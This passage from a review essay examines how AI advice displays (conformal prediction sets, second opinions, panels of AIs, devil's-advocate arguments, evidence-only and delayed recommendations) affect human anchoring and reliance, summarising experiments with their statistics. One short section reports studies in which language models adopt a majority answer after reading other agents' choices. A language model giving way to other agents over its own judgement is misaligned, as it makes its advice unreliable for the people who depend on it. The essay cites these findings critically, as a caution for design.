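These results are encouraging for showing alternatives, but they don't address anchoring on a wrong first answer. The clinicians had committed to their own lists of diagnoses before they saw any AI output, and then asked AMIE an average of about three questions per case. A clinician who sees five ranked diagnoses as soon as she opens a case has no list of her own to compare them with.

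### How conformal prediction decides what to show

A prediction set can be short when the model is confident and long when it isn't, whereas a list of five stays the same length. The usual method for building such sets is conformal prediction, which works with any model that gives each possible answer a probability-like score. It also needs calibration cases, which have known answers and were not used to train the model.

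For each calibration case, the method looks up the probability that the model gave to the correct answer and subtracts it from 1. The result is a score, and a high score means that the model thought the truth was unlikely. The designer then chooses an acceptable error rate, α, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. With n calibration cases, the threshold is the score at position

(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

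With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 10 percent, this is position 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose the 90th score is 0.8.

When a new patient arrives, the software calculates a score for every possible diagnosis and shows those at or below the threshold. If the model gives four diagnoses probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, their scores are 0.45, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. The first two are below the threshold of 0.8, so the doctor sees two diagnoses. If the model had given the first diagnosis a probability of 0.9, she would have seen only that one. With probabilities of 0.30, 0.28, 0.25 and 0.17, she would have seen three.

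The method guarantees coverage, meaning that the right answer will be in the set at least 90 percent of the time. If a new patient comes from the same population as the 99 calibration cases, the patient's score for the correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked with the calibration scores. So it has at least a 90 percent chance of being in one of the first 90, and when it is, the correct diagnosis is in the set. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, though a poor model needs larger sets.

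The guarantee is an average over many patients and doesn't apply to each one. If 80 percent of patients have common conditions and their sets contain the right answer 98 percent of the time, the sets for the other 20 percent need to contain it only 58 percent of the time for the overall figure to reach 90 percent. A doctor who reads "90 percent" beside a rare case could be badly misled. The guarantee also fails if the hospital's patients no longer resemble the calibration cases.

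### Conformal sets against lists of three

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues tested whether this variation in length helps people in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024). Each of 450 online participants did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion expressed in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a Wikipedia sentence, for example as a company or a politician. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 always saw three suggestions, and 50 saw a conformal set.

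The researchers chose the error rate so that the two kinds of set would contain the right answer about equally often. They told participants how often the sets contained the right answer, but not which suggestion the model gave the highest probability. After each answer, participants learned whether it was right. The table gives the average size of the conformal sets and the differences in accuracy, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

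| Task | Average size of conformal set | List of three against no help | Conformal set against no help | Conformal set against list of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 1.82 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

People were more accurate with conformal sets than with lists of three suggestions on every task. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1 percent of the time with conformal sets and 55.4 percent with lists of three. Conformal sets clearly made people faster on the name task, but not consistently across tasks.

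The benefit was greatest when the set contained a single suggestion. A set of one is just a recommendation, so much of the advantage came from removing alternatives when the model was confident. A follow-up on the emotion task used a less efficient version of the method, whose larger sets averaged 2.77 suggestions. Accuracy was 56.9 percent, though a difference of about two points between groups of 50 could be chance. People did about equally well on sets of the same size in both versions, but the less efficient version gave them fewer sets of one.

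A second follow-up compared a weaker and a stronger model on the object task. The stronger model greatly improved accuracy for people shown conformal sets, but helped people shown three suggestions much less. A stronger model produces more sets with only one option, while people with a fixed list still have to choose among three even when the model is almost certain.

People rarely chose an answer that wasn't among the suggestions. On the object task, people given a list of three chose from it 97 percent of the time, and the right answer was on it about 95 percent of the time. For every 100 photographs, about five lists lacked the right answer but people chose an answer outside the list only three times, so they must have chosen from a list that lacked the right answer at least twice. This is over-reliance as it applies to sets. With conformal sets, people chose from the set about as often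 as it was supposed to contain the right answer, but the sets they rejected weren't necessarily the ones that lacked it.

Hiding the order kept people from knowing which answer the model ranked first. On the emotion task, that answer was right 67.2 percent of the time, so people could have beaten both groups by copying it. The model's top answer was also more accurate than every group on the name task, but less accurate than every group on the object task. The trial by Cresswell and colleagues had no group that saw only the model's top answer, so it shows that conformal sets are better than lists of three, but not whether either is better than one recommendation.

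### Sets against a single answer

Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, had already compared sets with single answers and found that sets helped people. But Cresswell and colleagues object that Babbar's team hand-picked some of the images to highlight cases where the single answer was wrong, and a second option is bound to look useful in such cases. The result could differ on ordinary images, where the first answer is usually right and extra options are mostly distractions.

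*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger, preregistered experiment in which people labelled 16 images each. The researchers had artificially corrupted some images to make them differ from those the model had learned from. Participants saw the model's best answer, a fixed number of its best answers, or a conformal set.

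On easy images, people with conformal sets were no more accurate than people with the other displays, and sometimes less. On the unfamiliar images, Zhang and colleagues found some advantage for conformal sets, especially small ones. This may be because a model's first answer is less reliable on images unlike those it was trained on, so people gain more from looking at another. This result is the best evidence here that alternatives can improve on a single answer. But the task was labelling pictures, and we can't tell from higher accuracy alone whether people moved away from wrong first answers or found the right label more easily among a few candidates.

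Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to what people are supposed to do with a prediction set. The guarantee applies to the whole set, and the set doesn't show which member is likelier. Suppose the model gives the two diagnoses in the example probabilities of 0.55 and 0.25, but the doctor sees only the diagnoses. If the probabilities are accurate and she picks one diagnosis at random, she will be right 40 percent of the time. If she knew which one had the higher probability and chose it, she would be right 55 percent of the time.

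She will normally have evidence of her own, but the missing probabilities still matter. The model gives the first diagnosis a probability of 0.55 and the second 0.25, a ratio of 2.2 to 1. If she noticed something in the examination that wasn't in the model's input, and it favours the second diagnosis by 1.5 to 1, she should stay with the first. Without the probabilities, she would probably choose the second. Hiding the order stops her from anchoring on the model's top diagnosis, but it also hides information she needs to weigh her own evidence.

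Hullman and colleagues describe several ways of using a set. In the image-labelling experiment, some participants said they had chosen a label themselves and then checked whether it was in the set, while others had used the set to narrow down the labels they considered. The two habits resemble those of the senior physicians and the interns in the Japanese study. Someone who checks her own answer against a set should get a warning if it is missing, but someone who starts from the set may never think of an answer outside it.

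A cautious doctor might instead choose the treatment whose worst outcome, across all the diagnoses in the set, is least bad. The order matters less to her, because a dangerous disease may deserve a test even if it is unlikely. Since people can reasonably use sets in different ways, Hullman and colleagues warn against generalizing from any single experiment about which coverage level or method works best.

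A set can also satisfy its guarantee and still contain poor alternatives. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* reports a test of three conformal methods on models that classify abnormal cervical cells. The sets reliably included the true class, but they often also included classes that were unlikely judging by the labels several experts had given. Hirt and Markman found that only plausible alternatives reduced bias, so these unlikely classes probably do little to weaken an anchor, and they give the doctor more to rule out.

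### Order, number or signalled uncertainty?

None of these experiments varied only the order of the options. Spitzer and colleagues always ranked the diagnoses, and Cresswell and colleagues never revealed the ranking. Researchers could test the effect of order by showing the same five diagnoses to some doctors in the model's order and to others in random order. If doctors who saw the random order still chose the model's top-ranked diagnosis when it was wrong, the cause would be its plausibility rather than its position. A third group could see the random order with the model's ranks printed beside the diagnoses, which would separate the effect of appearing first on the screen from the effect of knowing the model's ranking.

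The number of options matters, and the evidence favours fewer. Participants did better with conformal sets than with lists of three, although the conformal sets contained fewer suggestions, and the radiologists would have lost nothing if their list had stopped at two. The right number also depends on how much work each option takes to check. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026) model this trade-off mathematically for shopping assistants in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, but they don't test it on people.

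The effect of signalling uncertainty is harder to assess, because the sets that signalled more confidence were also shorter. Cresswell and colleagues attribute the improvement to both features and can't separate their effects. An experimenter could give all participants the same conformal sets but tell only half that a longer set means the model is less certain. If the explanation made no difference, the shorter sets would probably account for most of the improvement.

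On present evidence, the most defensible design shows one answer when the model's confidence is high and two or three when it is low. This would help most with difficult cases where the model's confidence is low, but it would not help with confident mistakes. If the model gives a wrong diagnosis a probability of 0.97, the conformal set contains only that diagnosis, and the doctor sees the same thing she would have seen without conformal prediction.

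## Second opinions and panels of AI advisers

A prediction set can't expose a confident mistake, because its alternatives come from the model that made the mistake. A second adviser that makes different mistakes might expose it. People who see the two advisers disagree could examine the case more closely and reject the first adviser's answer only when it is wrong. Or they could trust the first adviser less in general and reject its correct answers too.

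### A second opinion on film reviews

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three preregistered experiments on second opinions with online workers. In the first, 428 people read 20 film reviews and decided whether each was positive or negative. An AI's answer was on the screen from the start, and it was right for 15 of the 20. One group saw only the AI's answer. Three other groups also saw the answer of a peer, a worker who had judged the same reviews earlier without AI. The peers agreed with the AI on about 77 percent of the reviews in the first of these groups, 50 percent in the second and 30 percent in the third.

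Second opinions reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance in all three groups. With the peers who agreed with the AI most, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 reviews and wrong on 5, so the average person avoided 0.6 of its mistakes (12 percent of 5) and lost 0.9 right answers (6 percent of 15). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

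To see whether people had become more discerning, Lu and colleagues modelled what happened when a peer disagreed with the AI on a particular review. They estimated that a typical worker accepted 87 percent of the AI's right answers without a second opinion, and 67 percent when one of the high-agreement peers disagreed. For the AI's wrong answers, acceptance fell from 79 to 55 percent. Disagreement therefore reduced acceptance by nearly the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong. Over-reliance fell by more than under-reliance rose, largely because these peers disagreed with 40 percent of the AI's wrong answers and only 18 percent of its right ones.

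People also responded to dissent that contained almost no information. The agreement rates in the paper imply that the low-agreement peers were right about only 42 percent of the reviews, which is worse than chance. When one of them disagreed with the AI, the AI was still right 74 percent of the time, almost exactly its usual rate. Workers would have done best to ignore these peers, but they had little way of knowing that.

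Lu and colleagues suspect that people used the amount of disagreement as a rough guide to the AI's accuracy, without working out who was right about each review. However, people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers even when the peer agreed with the AI, while the drop for right answers was smaller and not significant, so perhaps the second opinion made some people read more carefully.

The second experiment, with 516 people, tested whether the source of the second opinion matters. The researchers reused the peers' answers but told some participants that the answers came from another AI. This label made no significant difference to how people relied on the first AI, much as the supposed source of advice made little difference to doctors reading chest X-rays. Under-reliance rose in all four groups with second opinions, and over-reliance fell in three. Accuracy was significantly lower in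 two of the four groups than without a second opinion. Since people wrote all of the "AI" opinions, the experiment can't show what happens with a real second AI, which may get different reviews wrong.

### How much discernment a second opinion needs

Accuracy can fall along with over-reliance, as in the example of the redesigned screen that made doctors warier. Whether it does depends on how often the AI is right.

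If acceptance of right and wrong answers falls by the same number of points, d, and the AI is right in a share p of cases, then

change in accuracy = d × (1 − 2p)

If a second adviser's dissent makes people less likely to accept an AI's right and wrong answers by the same amount, it lowers their accuracy on yes-or-no questions whenever the AI is right more than half the time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI gets 70 of 100 questions right and the dissent lowers a person's acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 20 percentage points. She loses 14 right answers and avoids 6 mistakes, so she gets 8 fewer questions right. If the AI had been right on only 40 questions, the same dissent would have led her to get 4 more right.

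A second opinion improves accuracy only if it reduces acceptance of the AI's wrong answers by more than p / (1 − p) times as many percentage points as it reduces acceptance of right ones, where p is the share of answers the AI gets right. The film-review AI was right 75 percent of the time, so the ratio of the two reductions had to exceed 3. With the high-agreement peers, it was about 2. For an AI as accurate as the one that helped ear specialists, which was right on 95 of 100 images, the ratio would have to exceed 19. A second opinion that helps people work with a mediocre system could therefore make them less accurate when a hospital replaces that system with a better one.

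### Asking for a second opinion

Dissent is harmful when the AI is right, so Lu and colleagues let people choose when to see a second opinion. In their third experiment, 336 people judged the same reviews, and two of the three groups could press a button to see a peer's answer. Both of these groups under-relied on the AI significantly more than the group without the button, and they did not over-rely on it significantly less.

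But only 34 percent of people in one group and 39 percent in the other pressed the button, so the researchers also analyzed those who did separately. Among the 31 who consulted high-agreement peers, over-reliance was 47 percent, compared with 61 percent among similar people who had no button. Under-reliance was not significantly higher. Accuracy was 73 percent, compared with 69 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the 44 who consulted low-agreement peers, over-reliance fell but under-reliance rose.

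The result for the 31 people who pressed the button is the most encouraging in the paper, but they selected themselves. On average, they had less education and knew less about programming than those who never pressed it. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers paired each of the 31 with someone who had no button but had given similar answers about characteristics such as age and education. This pairing can't correct for anything the survey left out. A person who doubts the AI is more likely to ask for a second opinion and also more likely to reject the AI's answer, whatever the second opinion is. An experimenter could avoid the problem by giving everybody the button and randomizing whether pressing it brings up an opinion or a notice that none is available.

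The 31 were also not much better than chance at choosing when to ask for a second opinion. They requested one on 51 percent of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47 percent of those it got right. If the button did help them, it can't have been mainly because they used it when the AI was wrong.

### One, three or five AIs

With several advisers, people can see how many support each answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied this with 348 online workers, 260 of them in a comparison of panels of one, three and five AIs. Each worker judged 50 cases of one of three kinds: whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. Every AI was a simple model that got exactly 35 of the 50 cases right, and each answer came with a short written explanation.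 The workers gave an initial judgment, read the AIs' answers one after another, and then answered again.

Initial judgments were right 64 percent of the time on average. Final accuracy was significantly higher with three AIs than with one on two tasks. It averaged 73.7 percent versus 70.6 percent on the income task, and the medians were 68 percent versus 64 percent on the dating task. On the recidivism task, the number of AIs had no significant effect (p = 0.104). Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

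Three AIs could help either by supplying better information or by reducing anchoring on any single answer. Better information would be enough to explain these gains, since the workers improved by only 3 or 4 points. If three AIs are each right 70 percent of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 78 percent of the time. These AIs had learned from the same 500 cases, so their errors must have overlapped and their majority was probably right less often than that.

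Workers with three AIs were no better than workers with one at keeping a correct initial judgment when the advice was wrong, which suggests that a panel did not weaken the influence of AI advice. On the income task, workers kept such judgments 49 percent of the time against one AI and 38 percent against a majority of three. The rates were 73 and 68 percent for recidivism and 56 and 58 percent for dating. None of these differences was significant. Tsuchiya and Baba also found almost no significant differences between panel sizes on their other measures of reliance. The panel seems to have helped by giving better advice. Even so, the typical worker on the dating task did slightly worse with three AIs than each of those AIs did alone.

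This experiment measures how people revise a judgment they have already made. It can't show whether a panel would protect a doctor who sees several AI diagnoses as soon as she opens a scan. The film-review experiments are closer to her situation because participants saw the advice from the start. But Lu and colleagues had no initial judgments to compare against, so they could not tell which answers the advice had changed.

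### One dissenter on the panel

Disagreement among panel members affected workers much more than the size of the panel did. The table covers cases from the three-AI panels in which a worker's initial judgment differed from the majority's answer.

| Task | Panel | Switched when the majority was right | Kept initial judgment when the majority was wrong | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 21% | 57% |
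| Income | One dissenter | 46% | 60% | 51% |
| Recidivism | Unanimous | 54% | 42% | 53% |
| Recidivism | One dissenter | 31% | 75% | 47% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 32% | 57% |
| Dating | One dissenter | 37% | 65% | 48% |

When the panel included a dissenter, workers kept their right answers much more often but corrected their wrong ones much less often. Their final answers were, if anything, less accurate than when the panel was unanimous. Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority views because they reduce over-reliance, but the tradeoff is the same as in the film reviews.

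The researchers did not control when the AIs disagreed, which probably happened more often on harder cases, where both the majority and the worker are more likely to be wrong. The table therefore can't show how the same workers would have done on the same cases without the dissenter.

Relying less on a divided panel is also sensible. If three AIs are each 70 percent accurate and make independent errors, a unanimous answer is right 93 percent of the time. A two-to-one majority is right only 70 percent of the time, the same as a single AI, because the dissenting vote cancels one of the majority votes. With five such AIs, a unanimous answer is right 99 percent of the time, a four-to-one majority 93 percent, and a three-to-two majority 70 percent.

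This may help explain why five AIs were no better than three. When the five AIs split three to two, workers had to read five explanations to get about as much information as one AI would have given them. After these splits, workers' accuracy did not improve significantly on any task, and their confidence fell on two tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba blame confusion and information overload. Some workers said that disagreement confused them, but average ratings of confusion were not significantly higher with five AIs than with one.

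The researchers describe the influence of a unanimous panel as conformity, citing Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, in which people often gave an obviously wrong answer after everyone else had given it. People may conform to avoid disapproval, or because they take a majority as evidence. With AI panels, the second reason seems more important. Workers rated the pressure they felt from the AIs at between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the ratings were about the same with five AIs as with one. In a second study, giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly change accuracy or reliance.

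### When agreement means nothing

A majority view isn't evidence if the advisers' agreement doesn't predict whether they are right. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) created such a case in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asking 240 people whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. The language model GPT-5.1 had assessed each car from its photographs, from its technical details, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two partial verdicts. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed.

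When the partial verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right combined verdicts from 71 to 80 percent and lowered rejection of wrong ones from 38 to 25 percent. This is the reverse of the invented example, since acceptance rose for right and wrong answers alike. Accuracy on these cars improved by about 4 points only because the AI was usually right. When the partial verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing.

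This is stronger evidence about agreement than the panel experiment, because the researchers decided at random who could see the agreement and kept the AI's accuracy constant. It still doesn't prove that people were biased, because nobody had told them that agreement was uninformative, and agreement between advisers often is a good sign. But the partial verdicts came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake, more so than the verdicts of two doctors who examine a patient separately.

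It is unclear why dissent had no effect here but a large effect on the film-review workers. One possible reason is that when the partial verdicts conflicted, one of them always supported the combined verdict, so people saw two verdicts against one. The film-review workers saw one opinion on each side.

AI advisers may become even less independent if they see each other's answers. Researchers have repeated Asch's conformity experiment with language models as participants. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to adopt an answer after reading that other participants chose it, and that the effect grows with the number of those participants, up to about five. In one set-up in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Llama3-70B conformed 69.9 percent of the time when six other agents shared an opinion and 32.6 percent when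 three did.

These results count against one of Tsuchiya and Baba's suggestions, to let AIs debate and then show people the consensus or a summary of the arguments. A debate might correct some errors, but it could also produce a unanimous answer that several of the models would not have given on their own. A designer who wants agreement to be informative should collect each model's answer separately, preferably from models trained on different data.

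### An adviser that always disagrees

An AI devil's advocate argues against the recommendation whatever it is, so its disagreement isn't evidence that the recommendation is wrong. Any benefit has to come from its arguments. In this way it is like the customer who asked car experts for reasons against a price, except that the AI supplies the reasons itself.

*Dissenting Explanations* (2023), an early experiment with deceptive reviews, found that people over-relied on a model less when they were shown arguments against its prediction. The researchers make no claim beyond that one task, and they chose examples that were difficult for the model. Accepting fewer predictions does less harm when the AI is often wrong, so the result may not hold for a more accurate system.

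People may make poor devil's advocates because they tend to argue superficially when they have to defend a view they don't hold. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) gives this as a reason to use AI instead. It describes earlier work in which a language model challenged the conclusions of groups making risk predictions. The groups examined the information more carefully, and their decisions improved under certain conditions.

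*Confirmation bias* (2025) provides some evidence that arguments can help people catch an AI's mistakes. Participants answered questions with help from a language model that was right about 75 percent of the time. Those who saw no arguments were more confident in the model's answers and usually deferred to it, while those who saw arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong. However, this result came from an exploratory analysis, and participants' overall accuracy was lower than the model's.

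A system could also raise objections only when people are most likely to accept an answer without thinking. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving reasons against the AI's prediction only when the user's trust is high. Its hypothesis is that over-reliance will fall without an equal increase in under-reliance, so accuracy will rise. But if the two are rates, as in the film-review experiments, accuracy can fall even when under-reliance rises by less than over-reliance falls. With an AI that is right 75 percent of the time, accuracy would improve only if over-reliance fell by more than three times as many percentage points as under-reliance rose.

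## The view that the recommendation should come later or not at all

A second opinion or a counterargument leaves the AI's recommendation on the screen, where it can still anchor the person deciding. Some researchers therefore want designers to delay the recommendation until the person has made an initial judgment, or to show only the evidence. In experiments, both changes have made people less likely to repeat an AI's mistakes. It is less clear how much they worsen decisions when the AI is right.

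### Evidence without an answer

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, describes two imaginary friends with good judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends the answer, even when unsure of it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against that option and any others you raise, but never gives you an answer. When Miller surveyed the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. He argues that most AI advice nevertheless follows Bluster's approach.

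He calls the other approach hypothesis-driven decision support, or evaluative AI. In his example, a doctor is diagnosing a skin lesion that could be any of seven diseases. The software highlights the three most likely without recommending one. If she selects basal cell carcinoma, she sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then examine melanoma in the same way. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for skin-cancer images.

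Miller mainly argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one hypothesis. The usual explanations don't help, because they give reasons for the recommended answer and against the others. He also argues that his approach suits experts, who come up with a few likely options by intuition and then test them. In a study he cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. Those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. This is close to considering the opposite, except that Miller wants software to supply the evidence.

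Dropping the recommendation does not remove the AI's influence. If the software highlights three diseases out of seven, the doctor may never consider the other four, just as people rarely look outside a prediction set. Miller concedes that people who ignore an AI's explanations may ignore its evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes effort, which people tend to avoid. He recommends the approach for medium- and high-stakes decisions when people have time to explore, but accepts that Bluster can be more useful when time is short. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, likewise describes it as best suited to experts making decisions with serious consequences.

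Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of the idea in *Towards the New XAI*. They asked 302 online participants whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six features of each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw a model's prediction and the evidence behind it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges, also without a prediction.

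The researchers measured how strongly each feature supported a price range by its weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log [ P(feature, if the hypothesis is true) / P(feature, if it is false) ]

If a house's age is three times as common among low-priced houses as among others, the age has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of "low". If the house's location is only half as common among low-priced houses, the location has a weight of log 0.5, or about −0.7. The two weights add up to about 0.4 in favour of "low".

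The researchers chose 12 houses so that the model was wrong about six. When the model was wrong, people who saw its predictions gave the same wrong answer 74 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for people who saw the evidence for every price range. When the model was right, the two groups gave a different answer 18 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. People who saw evidence for every range also had confidence ratings that better matched their accuracy, and they took no longer than the other group. Hiding the prediction and showing only the evidence behind it worked badly. People in that group gave a different answer 41 percent of the time when the model was right, probably because they couldn't tell which price the evidence supported.

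Showing evidence for every price range lowered over-reliance about three times as much, in percentage points, as it raised under-reliance. On yes-or-no questions, that would improve accuracy if the AI was right less than about 76 percent of the time. With three price ranges the limit is lower, because a person who avoids the AI's wrong answer may choose the other wrong one. Le and colleagues had no group working without the AI, so we don't know how many of the remaining mistakes people would have made anyway.

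Evidence can also mislead people even without a recommendation. For one house, all the evidence for "medium" was positive, and all the participants chose it, but the right answer was "high". Although the model's prediction was hidden, anyone could recover it by adding up the weights for each hypothesis, because when all the hypotheses start out equally likely, as they did here, the model predicts the one with the highest total weight.

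### Sensitivity and the evidence threshold

A recommendation can change the kind of mistakes a person makes without changing the number, so accuracy alone doesn't capture all its effects. Psychologists who study yes-or-no judgments measure this change with two rates from signal detection theory. Suppose a doctor reads scans for tumours. Her hit rate, H, is the share of scans with a tumour that she reports as having one. Her false-alarm rate, F, is the share of scans without a tumour that she reports as having one.

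sensitivity: d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

evidence threshold: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity measures how well she distinguishes scans with tumours from healthy ones. The threshold measures how much evidence she requires before saying yes. A threshold of 0 is neutral, a negative threshold means she says yes on weaker evidence, and a positive threshold means she requires stronger evidence.

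If a radiologist has a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30, her sensitivity is 1.05 and her threshold is 0. If an AI's recommendations raise these rates to 0.80 and 0.42, her sensitivity stays nearly the same, but her threshold falls to about −0.32. When half of the scans show tumours, her accuracy falls only from 70 to 69 percent, but she finds ten more of every 100 tumours and raises 12 more false alarms on every 100 healthy scans. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a tumour than to send a healthy patient for more tests.

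### A word puzzle with and without recommendations

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures to compare recommendations with Miller's approach. Their 290 participants, all from the UK, judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. The puzzles included red herrings, words that suggested a theme that wasn't there. Participants did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. The AI's advice, which the researchers had prepared with GPT-4, was right 70 percent of the time.

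One group had no AI. The table shows how the evidence thresholds of the other four groups differed from that group's.

| What participants had | Difference in evidence threshold |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and tools for exploring alternative interpretations | −0.21 |
| Tools for exploring evidence and uncertainty, without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

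People needed less evidence to say yes whenever they saw a recommendation, and the option to explore alternatives made no visible difference (−0.21 compared with −0.19). This is the most direct evidence here that adding alternatives does not reduce anchoring. The largest shift came with explanations, although step-by-step reasoning was the most helpful format in the radiology trial.

Exploration without a recommendation produced a non-significant difference of −0.09, but this doesn't show that people kept the threshold they would have had without AI. The reported standard error of 0.06 gives a confidence interval from about −0.21 to 0.03, which includes both no effect and an effect as large as the recommendation's. The figures also don't establish that exploration alone was better than a plain recommendation. The two differ by 0.10, and if the groups were of similar size, the standard error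 of that difference would also be about 0.06, so it would not be significant. Only the recommendation with an explanation had a clearly larger effect than exploration alone.

Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. Exploring without a recommendation took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds when people saw only a recommendation. Over 100 cases, the difference would add up to more than half an hour.

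The lower threshold, which Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias", can be an improvement. Participants were very strict to begin with, with a baseline threshold of 1.16 in the statistical model. Someone with that threshold and a sensitivity of 1.05 would find 26 percent of the themes that were there and report 5 percent of those that weren't. Lowering her threshold by 0.19 would raise these figures to 33 and 7 percent. If half of the puzzles contained the theme, she would then be right 63 percent of the time instead of 61. A forensic analyst looking for suspects, Benk and Miller's opening example, might still prefer the stricter threshold, because a false alarm could mean accusing an innocent person.

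Deliberate deference could also have produced the shift. A person who trusts the AI will accept weaker evidence for a theme when the AI reports one and demand stronger evidence when it doesn't. The reported thresholds combine both cases, so if the AI reported themes more often than these strict participants did, following it some of the time would lower their average threshold.

Thresholds fell significantly between the practice puzzles and the test among people who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, but not among people who explored without a recommendation. Benk and Miller describe the recommendations as a "moving anchor", but the practice puzzles came with feedback, so people could also have learned that the AI was usually right.

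Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but no different threshold. But the participants were lay people, and Benk and Miller want to repeat the study with experts. They would also need to test whether recommendations shifted the thresholds of knowledgeable people as much as those of others, because both groups could have the same average threshold and still shift by different amounts.

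### Judging before seeing the advice

A less drastic remedy keeps the recommendation but delays it. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs, known as cognitive forcing functions, interrupt snap judgments. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied them to AI advice and tested them with 199 online workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestions and explanations immediately. Others had to click a button, answer on their own, or wait 30 seconds before seeing them.

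Together, these three designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestions immediately, but workers still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone. Workers gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more from the designs than people who don't.

Miller points out that the designs did not significantly improve performance overall. He also objects that when the delayed recommendation appears, the person still gets no help with any other option.

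Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested having people judge before seeing AI advice in a setting closer to professional work. The study recruited 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university and included 218 in the main analysis. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the student's silence showed a lack of engagement.

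One group answered, saw the AI's recommendation, and then gave a final answer. Another saw the recommendation first, answered, and then could reread the scenario and revise. Half of the recommendations matched an expert panel's choices, and the other half contained a deliberate error.

| | Judged first | Saw the recommendation first |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and reason both right, misleading recommendation | 53.5% | 37.3% |
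| Copied the misleading recommendation completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Plan and reason both right, good recommendation | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging first protected the trainees from bad advice. Those who saw misleading recommendations first did worse than a group without AI, while those who judged first did not differ significantly from that group. The trainees who judged first still used the AI. In scenarios with good recommendations, they corrected a wrong initial answer 19.5 percent of the time.

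The one-point loss with good recommendations was not significant, but Yan warns that the experiment wasn't designed to show that the two procedures are equivalent. The confidence interval for that comparison runs from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of about 12. The size of the loss matters because real systems are wrong less than half the time. If the true loss is 1 point, judging first improves accuracy whenever more than about 6 percent of recommendations are misleading, but that threshold rises to about 43 percent if the loss is 12 points.

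Yan's experiment can't show why judging first helped. Trainees who did so had their own answer to compare with the recommendation, but they had also committed to that answer. They may have noticed the AI's errors or been reluctant to change their minds.

The order of information also affects judgments that have no correct answer. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated each of four Amazon products three times on a five-point scale: after reading the product description, after seeing either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, and after seeing the other. The researchers edited the summaries so that each product had a positive and a negative version. Their statistical model implies that a positive summary raised people's attitudes, and a negative one lowered them, by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews but only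 about 0.4 points when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

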